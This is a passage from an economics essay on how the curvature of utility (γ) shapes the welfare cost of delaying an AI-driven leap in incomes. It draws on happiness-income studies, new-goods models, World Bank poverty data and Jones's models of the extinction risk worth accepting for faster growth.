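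Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times as high by 2030, and that a fifteen-hour week might then be enough. Output per person in Britain and the United States is already four to eight times its 1930 level, but full-time employees in both countries still typically work 35 to 40 hours a week.

Long hours don't prove that people still have pressing needs, because some people work for status or company and few employers offer a fifteen-hour week. But much of what people now buy with the extra income, such as mobile phones and cheap flights, was not for sale in 1930. Ramsey pointed out in 1928 that inventions "give us new needs", but Keynes left this out of his essay.

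### Happiness and income

In 1974 Richard Easterlin reported that average happiness in the United States had not risen with average income. Other researchers turned this into a claim about satiation. Richard Layard wrote in 2003 that once a country's income exceeds $15,000 per person, its happiness seems not to depend on its income. Stevenson and Wolfers point out in *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013) that Easterlin's own claim is broader. He holds that rising national income is not associated with rising happiness at any level of income.

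Stevenson and Wolfers tested the satiation claim with Gallup polls from 155 countries, in which people rated their lives from 0 to 10. They rescaled the answers so that one unit was the typical spread within a country. Among countries with GDP per head below $15,000, the average answer was 0.25 units higher when GDP per head was 2.7 times as high (one natural-log unit). Among richer countries, it was 0.67 units higher. With satiation, the second figure would be close to zero. Taken literally, the steeper slope means that γ is below 1 in rich countries, but these countries also differ from poorer ones in health and government.

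The best-known evidence for a plateau came from Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton in 2010. They used more than 450,000 responses from US residents, who answered yes or no when asked whether they had felt happy, worried or sad during much of the previous day. Feelings improved with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off, although people's ratings of their lives as a whole kept rising.

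Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used a finer measure. His software prompted 33,391 employed Americans through their phones at random moments to mark how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". In 1.7 million reports, happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, and the slope was almost identical below and above $80,000. Killingsworth suggested that the yes-or-no questions had created the plateau. Even in the lowest income group, over 70 per cent of the answers about positive feelings were the best available, which left little room for richer people to report anything better.

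Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent, whose happiness stopped rising with income at about $100,000. They suggest that a high income does not relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement and clinical depression. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster with log income above $100,000 than below it.

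All these differences are small. Median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. If this trend continued, a hundredfold rise in income would add about eight points.

### The very rich, and whole countries

Few surveys include anyone as rich as the person in the running example would become. *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared 33,269 Americans on a wide range of incomes with two groups of wealthy people, one of 2,129 and one of 49. The smaller group came from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans, and each member was worth over $125 million, according to Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reported that average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 for people earning $15,000 to $30,000, about 4.6 for those near $100,000,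 and between 5.5 and 6 for the wealthy.

A logarithmic line through the first two averages would reach 5.5 at very roughly $1 million a year and 6 at perhaps $5 million. The $4 million in the example lies within that range, so these data give no sign of a ceiling below a hundredfold rise in income. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* notes that they don't prove the money caused the satisfaction. The wealthy also enjoy being richer than almost everyone else, an advantage AI could not give to a whole population.

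AI would raise incomes within countries over time, so studies that follow countries over time are more relevant evidence. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026), in *Economic development and emotional well-being*, followed 33 European countries through four survey rounds between 2006 and 2023. When a country's GDP per person rose by 10 per cent relative to its own average, life satisfaction was about 0.12 points higher on a 0 to 10 scale, and emotional wellbeing was 0.09 points higher. Comparisons between countries gave similar figures. But the relationship within countries showed some signs of flattening, and in Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom it was negative or close to zero. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor found no significant link between long-run growth and happiness in ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018.

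### What these surveys can establish

If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, it has neither a satiation point nor a ceiling. But the surveys cover only part of the income range.

Going from $15,000 to $250,000 takes about four doublings of income. On a curve with γ at 1.1, the fourth doubling adds 81 per cent as much wellbeing as the first, whereas on a logarithmic curve each doubling adds the same amount. That difference would be hard to detect in Killingsworth's phone data, where income accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in happiness. But the curve with γ at 1.1 has a ceiling, unlike the logarithm. If incomes rise a hundredfold, a year's delay loses the equivalent of 3.7 years of present consumption with γ at 1.1 and 4.6 years with the logarithm. If they rise a billionfold, the losses are 8.7 and 20.7 years.

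Survey scales also complicate the question because they have a maximum score, even if wellbeing does not. In the comparison between European countries, each doubling of GDP per person goes with 0.93 more points of life satisfaction. At that rate, a hundredfold rise, or 6.6 doublings, would add 6.2 points, but a country that averages 7 out of 10 can gain only 3. Eventually each doubling must add less, or people must start using the scale differently.

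Gallup asks people to rate their lives on a ladder whose top is the best possible life "for you". If a new technology makes better lives possible, someone whose life has improved may still answer 7, because the top has moved up too. A flat average over several decades, like Easterlin's, could therefore hide a real gain. It could equally mean that people got used to their new comforts and ended up no happier, and it isn't possible to tell which from the answers alone.

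### New kinds of goods

In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell, an economist now at the research group Epoch AI, imagines a society whose only consumer good is the horse. Its economists would probably find that wellbeing approaches a ceiling as people get more horses. But a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. The economists would have measured γ correctly and still been wrong about how good life could become, because the ceiling they found applied only to horses.

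A simple version of Trammell's model shows how much this could matter. Let n be the range of different kinds of goods, with n = 1 today, and let a person divide their consumption c equally among them, so that they consume x = c/n of each. Their utility is

U = n × (2 − 1/x).

The number 2 is the lowest value at which people with today's consumption would want every kind of good now on sale. If the range of goods is fixed, utility follows a CRRA curve with γ = 2, so an extra dollar is worth 1/x² at consumption x. The table covers a one-year delay to a hundredfold rise in consumption and to any new goods that come with it.

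| Range of goods after the leap | Value of an extra dollar after the leap | Loss, in years of present consumption | Loss if consumption is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | One ten-thousandth of its value now | 0.99 | 1 |
| Twice today's | One 2,500th | 2.96 | 3 |
| Ten times today's | One hundredth | 18 | 19 |

In the last row, the value of an extra dollar has fallen only as far as it would with γ = 1, but the loss is 18 years rather than 4.6. New goods keep up the value of an extra dollar, but they also add wellbeing that this value does not measure. An economist who inferred γ from how people save in such a world would get 1 and underestimate the loss about fourfold.

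The last row also makes the demanding assumption that there will be nine more sets of goods, each as distinctive and valuable as everything now on sale. Trammell concedes that many new products are more like a larger loaf of bread, which only gives people what they could already get by buying more of an old product. A day also has only 24 hours, so someone who takes up a new pleasure usually gives up some of an old one.

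Trammell's main evidence is that people seem more averse to risk than to uneven consumption over time, as the model predicts. The estimates corrected for publication bias do not clearly show this gap, because the γ implied by saving is above the figure for risk aversion from economics journals and within the range from finance journals. Trammell also points out that habits, or a wish to keep up with the neighbours, would produce the same gap. In those cases people would still want more money as they grew richer, but it would improve their wellbeing less than the new-goods model implies.

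Estimates of past welfare growth depend heavily on how they account for new goods. *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy* puts the growth of US economic welfare between 1800 and 2000 at anywhere from 1.5 to 10 per cent a year, depending on the measure. Over 200 years, the lower rate multiplies welfare by about 20 and the higher rate by about 190 million.

The same difficulty affects the size of the leap. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) describes an economy in which food production grows by 5 per cent a year. People then invent string quartets, which grow in number by 1 per cent a year and gradually take up most spending. Measured growth falls towards 1 per cent, although everyone has as much food as before and music as well. Therefore, even someone who knows γ could not infer how much better people's lives will be from a forecast that AI will raise real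 GDP a hundredfold.

### Wants that may have no limit

Some wants might escape the ceiling on ordinary consumption, and these affect the welfare loss from a delay differently from the loss from a forfeiture. Longer life also escapes the ceiling, but in a different way, because each extra year brings a whole year's wellbeing.

Relative position adds little to a whole society's loss from a delay, because when one person moves up a ranking, somebody else moves down. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) remarks that positional goods may stay scarce even when AI makes most production cheap. But a delay may hurt the people whom AI would have promoted and help those they would have overtaken, and the same is true if the leap never comes. Rich people's happiness also partly reflects their rank, so other estimates of the loss may be too high.

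Gifts are more important. Keynes thought it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for others after it had ceased to be reasonable for oneself. As long as some people are poor and donors' new wealth would reach them, a year's delay deprives them of a year of help, so gifts increase the welfare lost from a delay as well as from a forfeiture. An analyst who already counts the recipients' losses should not also count the donor's unmet wish to give. If AI makes the recipients rich too, gifts to them are subject to the same ceiling as anyone else's consumption.

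Other aims may scale with resources, such as exploring more of the universe or supporting a larger population with good lives. Suppose γ is 2 for a person's own consumption, and every dollar they give to such an aim does a hundredth as much good as an extra dollar of consumption does now. They would raise their own consumption to ten times today's level, where an extra dollar of consumption does as much good as a dollar given away, and give away the rest. The loss from a year's delay is then worth 1.8 years of present consumption if their income would have risen a hundredfold, and 101 years if ten-thousandfold.

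That calculation assumes that the aim produces value each year and that the number of years is fixed. If the aim is to finish something, such as a map of the galaxy, and the resources will still be there later, people who start a year late lose little. They lose all of the value only if the leap in incomes never comes.

### Averaging over γ

Since nobody knows whether wellbeing has a ceiling, an analyst might give each possible γ a probability and average the losses. For very large leaps, the lowest γ determines almost all of the average. If the analyst gives a 90 per cent chance to γ = 2, 9 per cent to γ = 1 and 1 per cent to γ = 0.5, almost all of the average loss from delaying such a leap comes from the 1 per cent chance that γ is 0.5.

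| Rise in consumption | Average loss from a year's delay, in years of present consumption | Share of the average due to γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredfold | 1.5 | 12% |
| A millionfold | 22 | 90% |
| A trillionfold | 20,000 | Over 99.9% |

If γ is 0.5, the loss grows with the square root of consumption, so it eventually exceeds the other two losses, however small its probability. In the same way, the lower of Weitzman's two discount rates dominates their average a century ahead.

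One objection is that the average depends on the unit. In the table, an extra dollar today is worth the same on every curve. An analyst could instead make an extra dollar after the leap worth the same on every curve. For a hundredfold rise, the losses would be 9,900 at γ = 2, 460 at γ = 1 and 180 at γ = 0.5, and the highest γ would dominate the average. Nothing in the mathematics favours either unit, so anyone who averages has to defend their choice. The first unit is better here because people have to weigh the loss from a delay against things they value at today's incomes, such as years of life.

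The probabilities also have little evidence behind them. No study comes close to showing whether a 1 per cent chance of γ = 0.5 at a trillion times today's consumption is too high or too low, yet the average is almost proportional to that chance. One reason to make the chance very small is that, as shown earlier, a person with this utility curve would starve for a year to avoid delaying a hundredfold rise. Another is that γ may vary with income, so evidence for a low value among people on $50,000 a year is hardly evidence about people a million times richer.

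Averaging also treats γ as an unknown fact. That is reasonable when we are unsure how much consumption benefits people, but less clearly so when the uncertainty is moral, such as how much weight to give an aim that scales with resources. Some philosophers would average over moral views too, while others would act on the view they find most convincing, partly to prevent an unlikely view with enormous stakes from determining the choice.

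For a hundredfold rise, an analyst can avoid most of these problems by reporting the losses at γ = 1 and γ = 2 and adding a case with new goods. For a much larger rise, it is better to report the losses with and without a ceiling separately than to combine them. For a millionfold rise, the loss is 1 year if γ is 2, 14 years if γ is 1 and about 2,000 years if γ is 0.5, so an average of the three would depend mostly on the probability the analyst gives to γ = 0.5.

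## Counting people at different incomes, above all the global poor

The calculations so far are for one person, or for a representative person with the average income. A delay would affect billions of people, and an extra dollar is worth far more to some of them than to others. Adding up their losses shows who bears most of the loss, and whether using the average income gives roughly the right total.

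### How the loss varies with income

Suppose AI would raise everyone's income by the same factor, k, and the rise comes a year late. A person with income y loses

u(ky) − u(y) = y^(1−γ) × (k^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ).

The last part is the loss from the earlier table for a sudden jump, and it is the same for everyone. The loss varies with income only through y^(1−γ). When γ is 1, everyone loses ln k. When γ is 2, the loss is proportional to 1/y, so a farm labourer on $1,000 a year loses fifty times as much as a lawyer on $50,000. At γ = 1.5 the labourer loses about seven times as much as the lawyer, and at γ = 0.5 the lawyer loses about seven times as much as the labourer.

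Relative to their own consumption, though, the two lose the same amount. With γ at 2 and a tenfold rise, each loses 0.9 years of present consumption, which is $900 for the labourer and $45,000 for the lawyer. The labourer's welfare loss is fifty times as large only because a dollar is worth 2,500 times as much to the labourer. Raising γ from 1 to 2 therefore makes the lawyer's loss small compared with the labourer's, but doesn't make the delay worse for the labourer in terms of the labourer's own income.

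The reversal at low γ also depends on everyone's income rising by the same factor. If AI instead brought both people up to $4 million a year, the labourer's income would rise 4,000-fold and the lawyer's only 80-fold. The labourer would lose nearly twice as much as the lawyer from delay at γ = 1, and about a tenth more at γ = 0.5. At γ = 2 the labourer's loss would stay close to fifty times the lawyer's, because both people almost reach the ceiling on utility whether their incomes rise by the same factor or to the same level.

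Policy analysts usually make such comparisons with distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to someone poorer. With average income as the reference point, the weight is

(average income / person's income)^γ.

For someone on a tenth of the average income, a dollar counts 10 times as much if γ is 1, 32 times if γ is 1.5 and 100 times if γ is 2. These weights suit small changes in income, not the output lost by delaying a large leap. A tenfold rise for the labourer adds $9,000 a year in output, but at γ = 2 the welfare lost for each year of delay is worth only $900 at the labourer's present marginal utility. Applying the labourer's weight to the $9,000 instead of the $900 overstates the loss tenfold.

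### The representative-person error

Consider a population of two people, one on $1,000 a year and the other on $19,000, and suppose that unlimited abundance comes a year late. With γ at 2, each loses 1/y, and the total is

1/1,000 + 1/19,000 = 0.00105.

An analyst who assumes both have the average income of $10,000 gets a loss of 2/10,000, or 0.0002. The true loss is about 5.3 times as large, and 95 per cent of it falls on the poorer person. Because 1/y rises steeply as income falls, using the average understates the poorer person's loss by far more than it overstates the richer person's.

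The error shrinks quickly at lower values of γ. At γ = 1.5, the true loss is 1.9 times the figure calculated from the average income. At γ = 1, there is no error if both incomes rise by the same factor, and at γ = 0.5, the figure from the average income is 18 per cent too high.

The World Bank publishes almost exactly the number needed for the world as a whole. *Combining Income Growth with Inequality Reduction Benefits Everyone* (Lønborg and Yonzan, 2026) describes the Bank's Prosperity Gap, the average factor by which people's incomes would have to rise to reach $28 a day. Someone on $14 a day scores 2 and someone on $7 scores 4. The index is therefore the average of 28/y, where y is a person's daily income in dollars, and at γ = 2 the loss from delaying unlimited abundance is proportional to that average.

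In 2026 the world index is 4.5. The average person consumes about $22 a day, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, and the index for someone consuming that amount would be only 1.27. So at γ = 2, the world's loss is about 3.5 times what it would be if everyone consumed the average amount. If each dollar is valued at what it is worth to someone with average consumption, a year's delay to unlimited abundance is equivalent to losing 3.5 years of world-average consumption per head, rather than one. In Sub-Saharan Africa, where the index is at least 11, the loss per head is nearly two and a half times the world figure.

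Most of this loss falls on people with very low incomes. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people, about one in ten, living on less than $3 a day, its line for extreme poverty. They live on $1.95 a day on average, so they bear at least 31 per cent of the world's loss. The 3.7 billion people on less than $8.30 a day, including the extreme poor, bear at least 57 per cent. Around 80 per cent of people live on less than $30 a day, according to Our World in Data, so the richest fifth can bear no more than about 4 per cent.

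The index covers only γ = 2, but a simplified world gives a rough answer for other values. In this world, 10 per cent of people live on $2 a day, 35 per cent on $5, 35 per cent on $14 and 20 per cent on $76. The group sizes follow the World Bank's counts, and the incomes are round numbers that average $22. The table assumes that everyone's income rises by the same factor.

| γ | Share of loss: people on $2 (10% of people) | People on $5 (35%) | People on $14 (35%) | People on $76 (20%) | True loss as a multiple of the loss at average income |
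|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 20% | 33% | 44% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 35% | 20% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 21% | 46% | 27% | 7% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 34% | 47% | 17% | 2% | 3.3 |

The last multiple is slightly below 3.5 because the simplified world has no differences within each group. At γ = 1.5, the central value from the evidence on behaviour and happiness, ignoring inequality understates the loss by more than a third.

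The survey data have weaknesses that affect these estimates. Our World in Data's *Prosperity gap* (2026) explains that surveys in rich countries measure income after taxes and benefits, while most surveys in poorer countries measure consumption. Rich households save part of their income, so $22 probably overstates average consumption. If the true figure were $20, the multiple at γ = 2 would be 3.2. An average of 28/y is also very sensitive to the lowest incomes. If a survey records $1 a day for someone who lives on $1.50, that person's score rises from 19 to 28.

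### The case for speed on behalf of the worse off

On these figures, diminishing marginal utility is a reason for haste, although it is usually cited as a reason to think that a delay does little harm. Anyone who sets γ at 2 because the rich gain little from more money must also accept that a year's delay takes 56 times as much welfare from someone on $1.95 a day as from an average American.

Bostrom argues that superintelligence should arrive even earlier if the interests of the worse off get extra weight, beyond the size of their gains. They have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Those who are old or sick are also less able to wait for better odds.

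Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and the youth of poor populations only partly offsets this. Their youth therefore doesn't give poor people more reason than rich people to be patient.

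Priority also depends on what makes someone badly off. If it is having few years left, the old count for more and the best date moves earlier, whereas if it is having lived only a few years, the young count for more and the date moves later. Bostrom thinks years already lived are the wrong measure. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment, and there is only one dose, the 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because of having lived less.

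Bostrom finds it more plausible to count a person's total lifespan. In rich countries this measure also favours speed, because today's young can expect to live longer in total than people who are now around 80. In poor countries, where many more children die in infancy, Bostrom does not find it obvious whether the measure favours speed. So the age-based part of the argument is least certain in the countries where most of the very poor live.

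Jones also remarks that people with low consumption, whether in the poorest countries or in the United States, would be more willing to risk their lives for a much higher standard of living, because a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to them. In Jones's formula with γ at 1, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to an average American and about 2 to someone who consumes a fiftieth as much.

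With γ at 2, however, the formula gives absurd results at low incomes. Jones sets its constant to match the American figure of 6, and the value of a year of life then falls below zero for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $16 a day. Nearly half of humanity lives on little more than half that amount. Taken literally, the formula implies that these people would be better off dead and should accept any gamble. A larger constant doesn't solve the problem, because one large enough to make life on $1.95 a day worth living would put the value of a year of an average American's life at 55 years of consumption.

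Jones is probably right that the very poor would accept more risk, since a person in great need has more to gain from a windfall. But we can't infer how much more from a utility curve with γ = 2 that fits American attitudes to risk. Comparing losses from a delay avoids this problem, because the constant in the utility function cancels when nobody dies.

### Whether the gains would reach the poor

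These arguments assume that the poor would share in the leap in incomes. Bostrom leaves aside whether they would, noting only that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others.

Economic growth has an uneven record of helping the global poor. Between 1990 and 2026, average consumption rose by about 70 per cent worldwide but by only 10 per cent among people in extreme poverty, from $1.80 a day to $1.95. This comparison understates how much growth helped the poor, because anyone whose consumption passes $3 a day leaves the group, so its average can never rise far. Hundreds of millions of people left it over this period. In East Asia and the Pacific, consumption grew by more than 6 per cent a year across most of the income distribution from 2000 to 2019.

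Most people still in extreme poverty live where growth has been weakest. The poorest people's consumption in Sub-Saharan Africa hardly grew from 2019 to 2025. The World Bank expects that by 2030, 87 per cent of the extreme poor will live in that region or in countries affected by conflict or fragile government. The World Bank (2026) puts the worldwide rate of extreme poverty at 9.8 per cent this year, down only slightly from 10.1 per cent in 2024.

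AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The Bank thinks AI could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. But most of the extreme poor are unlike typical AI users in middle-income countries. Lønborg and Yonzan report that only 22 per cent of people in low-income countries own a smartphone, and 2.2 billion people worldwide do not use the internet.

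The World Bank describes "small AI" that needs little equipment because it works through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. Its examples include better weather forecasts for farmers and faster medical screening. The Bank also warns that productivity will rise slowly where electricity, schools and institutions are poor. EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies. That gain would be useful, but far smaller than a tenfold rise in everyone's income.

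This evidence concerns today's AI, and a technology that could make the world many times richer might also build the missing power lines. It might equally reduce the value of poor people's labour, which is the only productive asset of nearly all poor households, according to the World Bank's poverty report. If machines did most work more cheaply, wages could fall, and households with no land or shares would depend on cheaper goods or on other people's generosity. Automation may reach poor households later than others. Roy (2026), in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, reports that the share of jobs that generative AI might automate is over three times as high in rich countries as in poorer ones. But Roy also reports the World Bank's warning that advanced models may widen the gap between countries that have the basics and countries that don't.

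With γ = 2, if unlimited abundance reached everyone, the loss from a year's delay would be 3.5 years of world-average consumption per head. If it reached everyone except the extreme poor, the loss would be at most 2.4 years. If it missed everyone on less than $8.30 a day, the loss would be at most 1.5 years. If it reached only the richest fifth, the loss would be at most 0.15 years, because those people already have most of the utility the curve allows.

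Whether the gains arrive at all matters more than how soon. If they would reach a village ten years after New York, and delaying AI by a year pushed back both dates by a year, the villagers would still lose a full year of the better life, apart from discounting and deaths during the wait. The lag matters much more if something other than AI causes it. Suppose the village cannot use AI until it gets electricity in 2040, and the power company keeps to its schedule whatever happens to AI. If advanced AI were then postponed from 2030 to 2031, the villagers would lose nothing, as long as the technology was ready by 2040.

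### Who bears the risk

In the models used here, an existential catastrophe kills everyone, so the poor face the same chance of death from it as the rich. Their share of the benefits is much less certain. If someone in extreme poverty has only a 50% chance of sharing in the leap in incomes, their expected gain from an earlier launch is half what it would be if they were sure to share in it, but their risk of dying in a catastrophe is the same. If the gains would never reach them, a delay that makes AI safer would not reduce their consumption.

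Bostrom's and Jones's claims about the poor therefore hold only if the poor get a large enough share of the gains. The claims also concern people's interests, which may differ from what people want. Bostrom acknowledges that groups may disagree about how dangerous AI is, and that an old person might prefer a delay for a grandchild's sake. A labourer might likewise accept a gamble for their own sake but refuse it for their children's. The poor also have little say in the matter, because a few companies in a handful of economies control the most advanced models, as the World Bank notes.

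### Helping the poor during a delay

A high γ makes delay costly to the poor relative to the rich, but it also makes that cost cheap to offset. If a person's income doubles, they gain

u(2y) − u(y) = 1/y − 1/(2y) = 1/(2y)

at γ = 2. Unlimited abundance would give them 1/y, so doubling their income for the year of the delay makes up half the loss. The table gives the share of the loss that a doubling would offset.

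| γ | Tenfold rise delayed | Hundredfold rise delayed | Unlimited abundance delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | None |
| 1.5 | 43% | 33% | 29% |
| 2 | 56% | 51% | 50% |

Doubling the consumption of all 811 million people in extreme poverty would cost about $580 billion a year at American prices, or 0.9 per cent of world consumption. Raising them to $8.30 a day would cost 2.8 per cent of world consumption. At γ = 2, this would offset at least three-quarters of their loss from delaying unlimited abundance. In the simplified world of four groups, doubling the incomes of everyone on $2 a day would require each person in the richest fifth to give up $1 of their $76 a day. At γ = 2, the recipients would gain over 700 times as much utility as the donors would lose.

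At γ = 1, the same transfer would still be well worth making, since the gain would be about 26 times the donors' loss. It would do little to make up for the delay, though, because it doubles the recipients' income only once, while a hundredfold rise is worth 6.6 doublings. But at γ = 1 the poor also lose no more than anyone else from delaying a rise by the same factor. The claim that delay is especially hard on the poor therefore depends on a high γ, at which modest help would also make up for much of their loss.

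These calculations assume that every dollar sent raises the recipients' consumption by a dollar. Delivery would be hardest in countries at war or with weak governments, where many of the extreme poor live. If a third of the money never reached them, doubling their consumption would take 1.3 per cent of world consumption instead of 0.9, which is still small compared with the benefit.

It is more doubtful whether anyone would pay for such a transfer. Rich countries could have afforded one for decades and have not made it. If they would not make it during a delay either, the poor bear the full loss, however little it would cost to help them. A transfer offsets the loss from a delay only if it would not have happened otherwise, for instance if it is part of the agreement that imposes the delay.

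Similar doubts apply to the case for speed. If AI made labour much less valuable, the poor would share in the new wealth largely because others chose to give it to them. An analyst who assumes that the rich will be generous only after the leap needs a reason, and a fair one is that giving becomes easier as donors get richer. If a donor's income rose a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would equal their entire income today. But an analyst who expects no generosity at any time should lower the estimates of both the help the poor would get during a delay and the loss the delay would cause them.

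Existing AI tools could also help the poor, alongside money. The World Bank says developing countries can benefit from AI without building the largest models, and advises them to adapt existing tools to local languages and needs. A delay that stopped only the training of more powerful systems would leave those tools in use. If better forecasts and advice raised a farmer's income by half, then at γ = 2 the farmer would gain a third of the welfare that unlimited income could add.

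## How γ sets the risk worth taking for faster growth

The losses described so far fall on people who stay alive. But the main reason to delay AI is that launching it too soon might kill everyone, and comparing that risk with lost consumption requires putting a value on life itself. Jones models this trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), and several later models start from that one. Jones asks how great a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth, and the answer depends heavily on γ.

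### What a year of life is worth

The model measures the value of a year of life in years of the person's own consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here u(c) is the utility of a year alive, with death set at zero, and u′(c) is marginal utility. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts the year's utility into money, and then dividing by c expresses that money as a multiple of the person's consumption.

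Jones derives v from the value of a statistical life. A typical American figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, or $250,000 a year. That is roughly six times average consumption, which is about $40,000, so Jones sets v at 6 for the average American. This is above 1 because marginal utility diminishes. If utility were proportional to consumption, v would be exactly 1.

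With present consumption set to 1, the CRRA formula gives

v(c) = ū + ln c when γ is 1, and

v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1) otherwise,

where ū is the constant that makes life better than death. Jones picks a different ū for each γ so that v is always 6 today. It is 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. All the curves therefore agree about the average American now, but they disagree about anyone richer. If consumption doubles, v rises to 6.7 at γ = 1, to 13 at γ = 2 and to 25.5 at γ = 3.

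### How long to run a dangerous technology

In the simpler of Jones's two models, people choose a number of years, T, for which to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by g and brings a chance δ that everyone dies. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year. Expected utility is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).

Running the AI slightly longer adds g × u′(c)c to utility through higher consumption, and loses δ × u(c) through the extra risk of death. People should continue until the two are equal, which happens when

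v(c) = g/δ.

In its summary of a lecture by Jones, Markus' Academy (2023) notes that population and the discount rate cancel out. Both multiply the gain and the loss equally.

Jones makes the generous assumption that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, and tries a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, an admittedly invented figure. The ratio g/δ is then 10, so people should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six.

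With γ at 1, this means solving 6 + ln c = 10. ln c has to rise by 4, which multiplies consumption by e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10 per cent growth, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

With γ at 2, the equation is 7c − 1 = 10, so c is 11/7, or about 1.57. Reaching that level takes only 4.5 years. The same formula gives the table's result for γ = 1.5, the central value from the evidence on behaviour and happiness.

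| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.3-fold | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Doubling the yearly risk, which is an invented number, to 2 per cent lowers g/δ to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody in the table should run the AI at all, including the person with γ at 1, who should run it for 40 years at the lower risk.

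That person also gains less from the gamble than the 55-fold rise suggests. A two-in-three chance of a utility of 10 gives an expected utility of 6.7, compared with 6 for leaving the AI off.

People with different values of γ will disagree about when to stop. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. For someone with γ at 2, the 40-year plan has an expected utility of 4.7, much worse than the 6 they have now. The opposite mistake does less harm, because someone with γ at 1 who has to stop after 4.5 years gets 6.2 instead of 6.7. So a planner who doesn't know people's γ has some reason to lean towards the higher value.

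### Why a higher γ lowers the acceptable risk

Economists usually say that with a high γ, further consumption brings smaller gains and life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so they have more to lose. Splitting v(c) into its parts shows how much each effect contributes to the decision to stop.

In the example, v has to rise from 6 to 10 before people stop. At γ = 1, they stop only because they have more to lose. The utility of a year alive, u(c), rises from 6 to 10, while the benefit of a one per cent rise in consumption, which depends on u′(c)c, does not change. At γ = 2, they stop mostly because further growth does them less good. The value of u′(c)c falls from 1 to 0.64, while u(c) rises only from 6 to 6.36.

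Rising incomes add less to the value of life in utility at γ = 2 than at γ = 1, and at γ = 2 that value can never exceed 7. The value of life in money rises much more at γ = 2, because each extra dollar adds so little utility for a rich person. Listing these two effects as separate reasons for caution at a high γ largely counts diminishing marginal utility twice.

### A single gamble

In Jones's second model, people decide once whether to adopt AI. If they do, everyone dies immediately with probability δ, and otherwise consumption grows faster for ever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. Future years count for 2 per cent less with each year that passes, as in the growth formula earlier. Let U₀ be the discounted utility of the future without AI and U₁ that of the future with it. Adopting AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U₁ exceeds U₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

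δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

The table gives this cutoff for 10 per cent growth and for infinite consumption. Jones assumes a γ above 1 in this model and uses 1.01, which is very close to logarithmic utility. The row for γ = 1.5 and the columns of gains and values, in years of present consumption, follow from the same equations.

| γ | Value of the future with 10% growth | Gain over a future without AI | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
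|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 538 | 189 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 371 | 38 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 342 | 17 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 323 | 6 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Each cutoff for 10 per cent growth is the gain divided by the value of the future that people put at risk. The cutoff falls between γ = 1.01 and γ = 2 only because the gain shrinks, by a factor of 11. The value at risk shrinks too, which raises the cutoff. If the value at risk had stayed at 538, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 3.1 per cent.

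For infinite consumption, and with no effect of AI on death rates, Jones's formula is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/θ),

where g₀ is growth without AI and θ is the effective discount rate. With γ at 2, v at 6, and g₀ and θ both at 2 per cent, it becomes

1/(1 + 6) × 1/(1 + 1) = 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or 7.1 per cent.

The first fraction arises because people today have a utility of 6 out of a maximum of 7, so unlimited consumption can add only a seventh of the maximum. The second arises because ordinary growth would close half of the gap to the maximum anyway, once later years are discounted.

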